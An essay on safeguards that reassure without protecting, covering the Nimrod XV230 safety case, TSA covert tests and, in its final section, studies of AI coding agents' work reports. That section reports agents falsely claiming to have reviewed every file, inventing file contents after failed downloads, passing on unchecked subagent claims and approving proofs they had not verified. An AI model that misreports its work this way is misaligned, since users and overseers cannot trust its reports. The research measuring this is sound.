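A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies and armed forces write safety cases, which can be thousands of pages long, to convince a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor. Provan and Rae explain in their podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?* that safety cases became popular after major accidents. Regulators had too little knowledge and access to control every hazard themselves, so they made companies prove that they were managing safety.

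On 2 September 2006 the crew of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, received a fire warning over Afghanistan within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. The aircraft exploded six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The most likely cause of the fire was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. Engineers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding equipment to it in about 1979 and installing a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

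The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this hazard. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft, so that people would identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

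BAE Systems, which had inherited the original manufacturer's business, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In the summary reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave describes how the fire hazard got past all three organisations.

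BAE had identified the danger around the duct as hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave concluded that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

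QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. The project team also signed it off without reading the reports carefully. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. It then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and it classified one of them, H73, as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and other staff at the Nimrod's home base, who were the people most likely to know where an old aircraft leaked, had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

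Approval by several organisations is much stronger evidence than approval by one if each organisation checks independently. If three reviewers independently carry out a check with a likelihood ratio of 4.9, their combined approval has a ratio of about 118. If the second and third approve only because they trust the first, the ratio stays at 4.9, and if the first reviewer's check could not detect problems, the ratio is 1. QinetiQ could not have added independent evidence about reports that it had not read.

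Nobody noticed, partly because almost everyone involved already believed that the Nimrod was safe. It had flown successfully for 30 years, so completing the safety case seemed like a formality. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling system had been in place for only about half of that time, the aircraft were getting older, and the RAF had begun to use them more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, with four months of work on the safety case left, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

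The organisation responsible for supporting the aircraft was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, amid repeated reorganisations. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's description of the ministry's approach to safety as "cavalier". He blamed structure, culture and procedure, and did not think people were indifferent to the danger.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. His conclusion is fairly convincing because BAE had already listed the fatal hazard, and someone only needed to assess it properly and pay for a remedy. Still, such judgements are easier to make after a fire, when everyone knows which hazard to look for.

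It is less clear that the Nimrod safety case was worse than having none. Haddon-Cave says safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. But people already believed the Nimrod was safe, and did the paperwork badly for that reason. The safety case probably reinforced their belief, though its main harm seems to have been a wasted opportunity to find hazards.

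Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents to justify their invoices, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft described them as they were designed decades earlier, without accounting for the effects of age, and auditors paid more attention to how a safety case was produced than to whether it was right. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made much the same complaint several years earlier. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

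### How strong the evidence is

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, field observation and accident inquiries, which can show how paperwork fails but are poor for estimating how often it does. Lim and colleagues' interviewees thought much of their paperwork was pointless, but workers can be wrong about which precautions protect them, especially against accidents they have never seen.

Investigators also start from disasters that have already happened. Learning whether a bad safety case makes an accident more likely would require comparing the safety cases of systems that failed with those of systems that did not. Haddon-Cave's findings show why this comparison matters. If most military safety cases had the same faults, and most of the aircraft never caught fire, a faulty safety case is a poor predictor of a crash. The same findings strongly support the more modest conclusion that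 a completed safety case was little evidence that an aircraft was safe.

Provan and Rae observe that the people who report successes with safety cases tend to be heavily invested in the method, while its opponents point to accidents at organisations that had safety cases. Neither side is likely to persuade the other. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), take seriously the worry that people who set out to argue for safety will overlook evidence of danger. They also note that for most safety activities, including safety cases, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost, because the effect is so hard to measure. Surgical deaths are common enough for researchers to compare death rates before and after a checklist is introduced, but catastrophic fires on one type of aircraft are too rare for such a comparison.

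Injury statistics don't show whether safety paperwork works either. Construction employed 9% of Australian workers in 2023 but had 23% of the deaths at work, which makes its death rate about three times that of all other industries combined. Lim and colleagues think the fact that these deaths persist after decades of safety management suggests fundamental problems. Raheemy and colleagues make a similar argument about North America, where the rate of serious injuries and deaths in construction has stopped falling. Both patterns could occur if the paperwork were useless, or if it prevented many deaths in an industry that would otherwise be even more dangerous.

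However, Raheemy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and others, which noted that stricter safety policies can reduce workplace accidents, although excessive regulation may bring diminishing returns and encourage people to follow procedures for their own sake. Paperwork plausibly follows the same pattern. A first risk assessment may reveal a hazard that nobody had considered, but a fifth form about the same hazard will probably reveal nothing new. Raheemy and colleagues say that researchers need more evidence to establish that clutter causes serious injuries.

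Documents can also be useful for reasons other than reducing the hazard they describe. A method statement tells several contractors who will do what and when. It can also help a company meet a legal duty and show later that it did so. The Nimrod papers let investigators trace one hazard through three organisations and identify where each had failed, and the falsified pipeline reports in Maryland also helped investigators. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. A form that fails to reduce a hazard can therefore still be useful, but nobody should count it as a safeguard.

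### Removing paperwork without removing protection

Critics of safety paperwork often recommend reducing it, but Lim and colleagues warn that the consequences of removing supposed clutter remain untested. An organisation that removes a document without first finding out what it does could lose a valuable protection.

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety practitioners and observed work at 11 building sites, then sorted the safety clutter they found into 11 types. Most types are "conditional", meaning that a useful activity has become wasteful because it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or inaccessible to the people who need it. These activities usually need to be redesigned. "Pure" clutter has little value in any form, so an organisation can drop it. The classification should help managers identify what is wrong more precisely, but the study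 did not test whether acting on it reduces injuries.

Some paperwork is easy to assess. A contractor told Lim and colleagues about a company that had installed tracking devices in its vehicles and was in constant contact with the drivers, but still made them complete its old journey forms. If the forms existed only to tell the office where people were, the tracking did that better, and the company could have dropped them at very little risk. A long method statement that contains one vital instruction about a live cable is harder to deal with, because throwing it away would lose the instruction, but workers could easily miss it on page 27.

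Haddon-Cave recommended keeping military safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Rae finds the renaming slightly paradoxical, because anyone who identifies and controls hazards implicitly claims to make the system safer, and a regulator can challenge an explicit claim more easily.

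The British military kept both the documents and their old name. *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on safety cases for aircraft, warns that the thinking behind an argument matters more than the diagram of it. The manual's worked example still starts from the claim that the aircraft is "acceptably safe", but requires the author to specify the operation and the environment. It then calls for evidence that crews' orders exist and that crews follow them when flying.

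## Security measures that reassure without protecting

A visible security measure can have real effects even if it would never catch anyone. A terrorist may abandon a plot because an airport checkpoint looks thorough, and a nervous passenger may board for the same reason. A safety case has no such effect on a fuel leak. It is therefore harder to tell a sham from a safeguard in security than in a hospital or on a building site.

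The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater". According to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), he coined it specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States. Congress created the agency in November 2001.

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines security theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it by its results, as measures that reassure people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". A measure can meet one definition without the other. After the attacks of September 2001, National Guard troops stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns. They were there to calm people, but they might still have deterred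 an attacker who didn't know the guns were empty. Conversely, engineers may build a scanner to detect bombs, but it may fail to detect any.

### Why ineffective measures survive

People can feel secure without being secure, and the reverse. Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that the feeling tends to match the reality when people have enough examples and are not too emotional to learn from them. Burglaries are common, so crime rates soon show whether a new type of alarm works. But if there were no terrorist attacks before or after a new security system was introduced, nobody can tell whether it did anything.

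Suppose serious attempts to attack aircraft come once a decade on average. A useless measure then has a 37% chance of being followed by ten quiet years. Even if a measure stopped every attempt, it would take about 30 quiet years before the chance that a useless measure would have the same record fell to 5%.

Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to add measures. In *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things*, Schneier (2007) describes how the Boston police mistook a cartoon's blinking advertisements for bombs, shut down parts of the city and spent more than $1 million on the response. He thinks they overreacted because the devices looked like film bombs. If one had exploded, people would have demanded resignations, but nobody would have asked why the police had missed a bomb in an ordinary backpack in a cinema.

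On Schneier's account, officials get the most blame for missing a threat the public already fears, usually the method used in the last attack. Nobody could blame the TSA for failing to detect liquid explosives until 2006, when police uncovered a plot to use them and restrictions on liquids followed. Schneier is inferring motives, and officials might sincerely expect the next attacker to copy the last one. Either way, they have little reason to find out whether the measure works.

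### Undercover tests at US airports

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a gun or an imitation bomb through security. The weapon is a planted defect, a known fault used to measure how often a check finds such faults.

The best-known results come from tests by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. Their sources were officials briefed on the results. The Inspector General's public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), gives neither the failure rate nor the number of tests. (The misspelling is in the original.)

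John Roth, then the Inspector General, was limited in what he could say publicly. In his congressional testimony, *TSA* (2015), he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested. He attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. The ABC report describes expert "Red Teams" at dozens of airports, but Roth said the testers were ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training". These discrepancies are a reason for some caution about the figure of 67, although it fits his description.

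The difference matters because TSA's defenders often argue that the testers know too much about its procedures. In 2013 John Pistole, then TSA's administrator, called red-team testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners' procedures were. That may have been a fair objection to some earlier tests, but it doesn't apply well to the 2015 tests if Roth described his auditors accurately.

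The evidence for 2017 is thinner. ABC News asked a source familiar with that year's secret report whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The same source said that this was an improvement on 2015. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) discloses only that testers found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures, and that the office made eight recommendations.

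If the press figures are right, getting through security was very weak evidence that a passenger was unarmed. Nearly all harmless passengers get through, and in 2015 about 96% of armed testers did too, so a harmless passenger was about 1.04 times as likely to get through as an armed one. At a failure rate of 80%, that ratio is still only 1.25.

### How TSA tested itself

TSA also runs its own covert tests. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that many of these tests were not well concealed.

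Staff at each airport tested their own screeners, and teams from headquarters then repeated some of the same scenarios. Detection rates should have been similar in both sets of tests. They were for checked baggage, but at passenger checkpoints screeners consistently did better when their own airport ran the test. GAO's auditors watched some of these tests. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during testing, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because officials hid the weapon in the same bag every time. Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO observed and failed many of those run by headquarters.

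TSA nevertheless reported the airport-run results to the White House Office of Management and Budget every quarter as a measure of its performance, so the testing, which was meant to expose empty displays of security, had partly become an empty display too.

Another TSA office, Inspection, took more care. It told an airport's security director about a test only just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because screeners warn each other. GAO found Inspection's results sound. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a web page tracking its recommendations, records that TSA later concluded that the other tests, including those run by headquarters, were too unreliable for national analysis, and that it introduced a new system, Index Testing, in 2020.

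TSA was slow to act on what the sound tests found. Starting in 2015, Inspection referred nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had closed only one. It did so two years after the referral, when the responsible office changed its policy. Three others went four to seven months without anyone in charge of them. However, only three of the nine concerned checkpoints or checked baggage, and TSA had taken interim steps on some of those still open.

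After screeners repeatedly failed in tests to recognise certain objects on X-ray images, TSA tried new rules, including one that required passengers to put electronics larger than a phone in a separate bin. Screeners detected more threats in the trial, and TSA adopted the rules nationwide. Schneier still lists scanning laptops separately among the measures that don't make anyone safer. The trial is evidence against him, though TSA changed several things at once, and better detection prevents an attack only if someone brings a bomb.

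### What an undercover test measures

An inspector of procedures checks whether screeners took the required steps. A covert test checks whether the weapon got through. In one of the 2015 tests, a man set off a metal detector and a screener patted him down but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. An inspector with a checklist could have ticked both the alarm and the search. (One can test an AI agent in the same way, by planting an error for it to find.)

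Covert tests still measure only part of what security is for:

successful attacks = attempts × share of attempts that get through.

The tests estimate how often a checkpoint misses weapons, but not how many attackers it deters. A checkpoint that misses 96% of weapons and deters nobody prevents about 4% of attacks. If it has the same miss rate but deters nine out of ten attackers, it prevents about 90%.

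The estimate of the second factor also depends on how well the testers hide things. A checkpoint that usually misses a carefully concealed device may catch most people who leave a gun in a bag. TSA says its officers find thousands of prohibited items a year, and recently found a knife inside a tube of toothpaste. As Rahmanan points out, these finds do not show how many attacks the officers prevented. Many of the owners may have had no plan to hurt anyone.

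### The value of reassurance

Schneier himself wrote the best-known defense of security theater, after visiting friends with a new baby. The hospital had given each baby an electronic ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm if someone carried the baby out of the maternity ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers, and that this was a good use of them.

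He argues that people make bad decisions when they are more afraid than the facts justify, so a cheap measure that calms them can improve their decisions. He gives the example of tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which became common after some widely reported poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner can get a syringe through the seal, but the risk of poisoning was minimal, and the seals brought people's fear closer to the actual risk. He even thought that posting the troops with unloaded guns was probably right. Security theater can also protect an institution from lawsuits, since a jury may not be satisfied with statistics about how rare abductions are.

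The argument holds only while people's fear exceeds the danger. If the danger grows and the measure stays the same, the measure keeps people calm when they should be worried. Schneier also accepts that security theater takes time and money, reduces freedom, and is usually not worth it. By 2009 he wrote that "It's not security theater we need" and preferred that leaders calm the public by acting calmly themselves.

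Security measures that reassure the public may also reassure the people responsible for security. Reassuring passengers can be beneficial, because they may choose to fly instead of drive, and driving is more dangerous. But reassurance does harm if a budget official sees an inflated detection rate and decides that checkpoints need no more money.

### Whether visible measures deter attacks

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation and the lead author of a textbook on airport security, told Rahmanan that screening is not theater. His main historical evidence is that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government began screening all passengers and bags in January 1973. The fall is much too large to be chance, but screening may not be the only cause. Cuba, a popular destination for hijackers, became far less attractive after it agreed with the United States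 in February 1973 to prosecute or return them.

In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), Schneier repeats his earlier argument that screeners only have to be good enough to deter attackers, because nobody will base a plot on getting a gun through if there is a decent chance of arrest. He thinks a 95% failure rate is too high to deter them.

How far screening falls short depends on the plot. The figures below assume that each attacker carries one weapon, that screeners catch or miss each attacker independently, and that catching one attacker ends the plot.

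| Weapons missed | One attacker succeeds | Four attackers all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (reported for 2015) | 96% | 84% |
| 80% (reported for 2017) | 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |

Even mediocre screening is a serious obstacle to a team, but a lone bomber may well accept a 20% risk of arrest. Whether either is deterred depends on the detection rate they expect, which may be far from the true one. This gives TSA a legitimate reason to keep its detection rates secret, but the secrecy also means that the public has to take the agency's word for how well its checkpoints work unless someone leaks the figures.

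Price asks how anyone could count attacks that never happened. One way to estimate deterrence is to study more common offenses. An agency could introduce a visible measure at randomly chosen airports, then use equally thorough extra searches at airports with and without it to compare how often people try to carry guns or drugs. Fewer attempts at the airports with the measure would be evidence of deterrence, unless attempts rose at neighboring airports. Covert tests at the same airports would show whether the measure also catches people. If it changed neither attempts nor detection, it would be theater, at least against ordinary offenders. Terrorists might respond differently, so captured plans and interrogations would also be useful, especially if they showed that plotters had rejected a target because of its security.

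Researchers can sometimes test the idea behind a security measure without waiting for an offense. TSA spent about $878 million between 2007 and 2012 on officers trained to spot signs of stress or deception in passengers. According to Roth, GAO examined more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people. He also mentions a customs officer who in 1999 thought a driver was acting "hinky", had the car searched and found explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. A single success like this shows that suspicion can find a threat, but it isn't enough to show that the TSA program works.

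Schneier thinks the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. He also thinks intelligence and police work do more good than guessing the next plot. Price replies that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that a locked door does not stop a bomb. Roth adds that 17 of the 19 hijackers in 2001 were unknown to the intelligence services. These are strong arguments for having some kind of checkpoint, but not for every rule enforced there.

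### The end of the shoe rule

In December 2001 Richard Reid boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes, and passengers and crew stopped him from setting them off. In 2006 the government began requiring passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints. It ended the rule in July 2025, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem credited better technology and several layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025).

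The shoes-off rule may have provided some real protection. After it ended, the Inspector General tested the new policy and found that it had "created a new security vulnerability in the system", according to a letter by Senator Tammy Duckworth that Capitol Releases published. The tests reportedly showed that some body scanners cannot scan shoes. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* notes that the full report is classified and that DHS disputes the claims. In April 2026 the recommended fixes were still "open and unresolved", according to WTOP's *TSA's "shoes-on" policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat* (2026).

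The old rule therefore probably covered a real gap, but only partly. Members of TSA's PreCheck program for low-risk travelers already kept their shoes on, and for a time TSA sent randomly chosen passengers through the PreCheck lanes without assessing their risk. An attacker could also hide the explosive somewhere else, as Schneier objected in November 2009, giving brassieres as an example. The following month a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear.

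### Badges issued before the checks

Airport workers can reach aircraft with a security badge, which is supposed to show that they have passed a background check. In *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, Newhouse (2026) reports that auditors found TSA had failed to enforce its own rules on these checks at about 20 airports. Some workers also kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

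A completed check can also miss people. In 2015 Roth's office had the National Counterterrorism Center compare more than 900,000 airport workers with its database, and found 73 with active badges and terrorism-related codes against their names. A code does not prove that someone is dangerous, but TSA could not have investigated these workers properly because government policy prevented it from receiving all the codes. Making airports wait for the results before issuing badges would fix the problem found in 2026, but it would not have stopped these 73 people from getting badges.

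## What AI agents say they did, compared with their logs

Anyone with the transcript can check an AI agent's account of its own work, whereas testing an airport checkpoint requires an undercover tester with a fake bomb. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files and told it to go through each, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

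### What an overclaim is

An overclaim is a statement in an agent's report that its own transcript contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file that it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) chose this definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* because it doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. An agent that fixes a bug correctly still overclaims if it says it ran tests that it never ran, and giving up halfway through a task is not an overclaim if the agent admits it.

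Language models make misleading statements of other kinds too, and the kinds differ in what a checker has to compare them with.

| Failure | What the statement is about | What a checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The world, or a text in front of the model | Known facts, or that text |
| Sycophancy | A question on which the user has expressed a view | That view, to see whether the answer merely echoes it |
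| Unfaithful reasoning | Why the model gave an answer | Whatever actually led to the answer |
| Overclaiming | What the agent did | The agent's transcript |

A reader can tell from the transcript alone that an agent has overstated what it did, whereas checking a fact takes outside knowledge and finding out what led a model to an answer takes experiments. The agent also had the same tool records when it wrote its report.

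Some earlier tests put an obstacle in the agent's way. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents could not download a file because the tool was unavailable. Some invented the file's contents, saved them and reported success. This shows that agents can conceal a failure, but it leaves open what they do when nothing prevents them from finishing the job.

### Five reviews that agents could have finished

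OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' set of tests, has five tasks. In each, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. The prompts included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its review and no pressure to hide anything. All the commercial models had room for every file, since even the largest collection takes up only 76% of the text that the model with the smallest limit can handle at once.

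Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line programs, and four models with publicly available weights in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused all three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

The rule for counting a file as touched was very lenient. A program searched each transcript for lines of text that occur in only one file of the collection, and one such line was enough, even if the agent saw it only in a list of search results. If an agent left any file untouched, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it.

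Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs they claimed a full review, in 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
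| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

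Every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete runs, but they did so in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim and usually left the gap unmentioned. Claude Opus 5 nearly always said how much it had covered, but after an incomplete review, this statement was wrong more often than right. Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but it disclosed only a quarter of its gaps.

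Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, and the model had never seen the contents of 85 of these. The judge recorded this as an unmentioned gap, although it would probably mislead a reader as much as a false claim would. By contrast, Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

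A good reviewer does not always need to open every file, and a sensible search may be the best use of limited time. This is a partly valid objection to the 67.9%, and perhaps to counting every silence as misleading, but it does not excuse the 409 runs in which an agent claimed to have read files it had not opened.

### How much a claim of completeness is worth

At most 47% of the agent's claims of a full review were true. It made 409 false claims and touched every file in 366 runs, so even if it claimed a full review in all of those runs, 366 of its 775 claims would be true.

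The claim would appear on 100% of complete reviews and 52.8% of incomplete ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. By Bayes' rule, it would raise the chance that a review was complete from 32% to 47%, so the review would still more likely be incomplete. Among individual models, that chance is highest for Grok-4.6, at 69%. It is 33% for GPT-5.6-luna and zero for Gemini, which never touched every file.

Even when an agent's claim was true, the agent may have read less than a reader would assume. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the text.

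### Missed defects and false assurance

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a payments program that stored and returned full card numbers. Smyth and colleagues first checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files. They then recorded how many defects the agents left out of their reports.

| Type of run | Defects missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
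| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed the most, so the comparison does not show that overclaiming itself makes a review worse. Detection depended on how much the agent had read. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and only 1.8% of the others. The type of task also affects the comparison, because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot.

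Overclaims do harm by giving false assurance. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 said it had read all of the roughly 100 files in full. It had not opened 22 of them, and one of those contained the only planted defect, a fraud alarm that could no longer trigger its response. A reader of that report has no reason to check the files again, whereas someone who knows that an agent skipped 113 proofs can read them or pay for another run.

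The size of this effect can be estimated by again assuming that every complete run claimed a full review. Reports with that claim would then have missed 46% of the planted defects, while a reader who believed them all would expect them to have missed about 32%.

An agent's log can't reveal every unfounded claim of careful work. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had followed the argument.

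### Dividing the work among subagents

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, other agents it starts and supervises. In principle this should help with tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. Below, a report counts as misleading if it falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention a gap.

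| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is a fair reading of the fourth row. A user doesn't know in advance which runs are incomplete, however, and for that user the last row matters more. It shows that requiring subagents cut the number of misleading reports by about a third. (Sonnet 5 was an exception, with slightly more of them.)

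The rise in the fourth row may also be partly due to a change in which runs are incomplete. Subagents may have finished many of the jobs in which a lone agent would have noticed a large gap and admitted it. The jobs left incomplete would then be those with smaller gaps that the main agent never noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". QinetiQ similarly approved the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports.

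### How far the benchmark generalises

Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose demanding tasks, with large collections in which the evidence for a defect was spread across files. They did this partly because real projects look like this and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents skip files in general. Five tasks is also a very small sample, however many times each model repeats them. The team designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against that model, though Opus 5 was still the most candid.

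The comparison between models is rougher than it appears in the table. Each commercial model ran in its own company's software, which can affect how much the model reads, and one version of Claude Code reportedly instructed Opus 5 not to use subagents unless the user asked for them. Results also depended on the host, with DeepSeek's model missing 61% of defects on one company's servers and 42% on another's.

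A program measured which files each agent touched, but an AI judge labeled the reports. Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same label every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or had just not mentioned the gap, so they barely affect the number of misleading reports. The agreement shows only that the judge is consistent, since it could repeat the same mistake eight times.

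Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. If those signs make them more careful, the rates on similar tasks would be higher in ordinary use.

### False reports in everyday programming

Records of ordinary work avoid artificial tasks and most of the worry about tests. *SWE-chat* is a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, recorded with the programmers' consent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 work reports from a random sample of these sessions against the preceding logs. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

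"Unfaithful" is a broader term than "overclaimed". It covers any statement that the records contradict or do not establish, including wrong explanations of a technical fault. Individual claims were more reliable than whole reports. The published accuracy scores for FaithDetector, the team's automatic checker, imply that about one in five of the claims it was scored on was unfaithful. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them separately.

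To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents conceded were false after users challenged them. They sorted these claims into four categories, with some in more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Announcing that a task is done when part of it is not |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
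| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one component for silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new version "healthy" after a check of the old one |

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request had not changed. The user noticed because its page still showed conflicts. The agent really had passed the tests, so an assessor who looked only for evidence of testing would have accepted the report.

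The percentages cover only false claims that users caught and agents admitted. Subtler false claims are probably underrepresented, because it is easier for a programmer to see that a page still shows conflicts than to see that an explanation is wrong.

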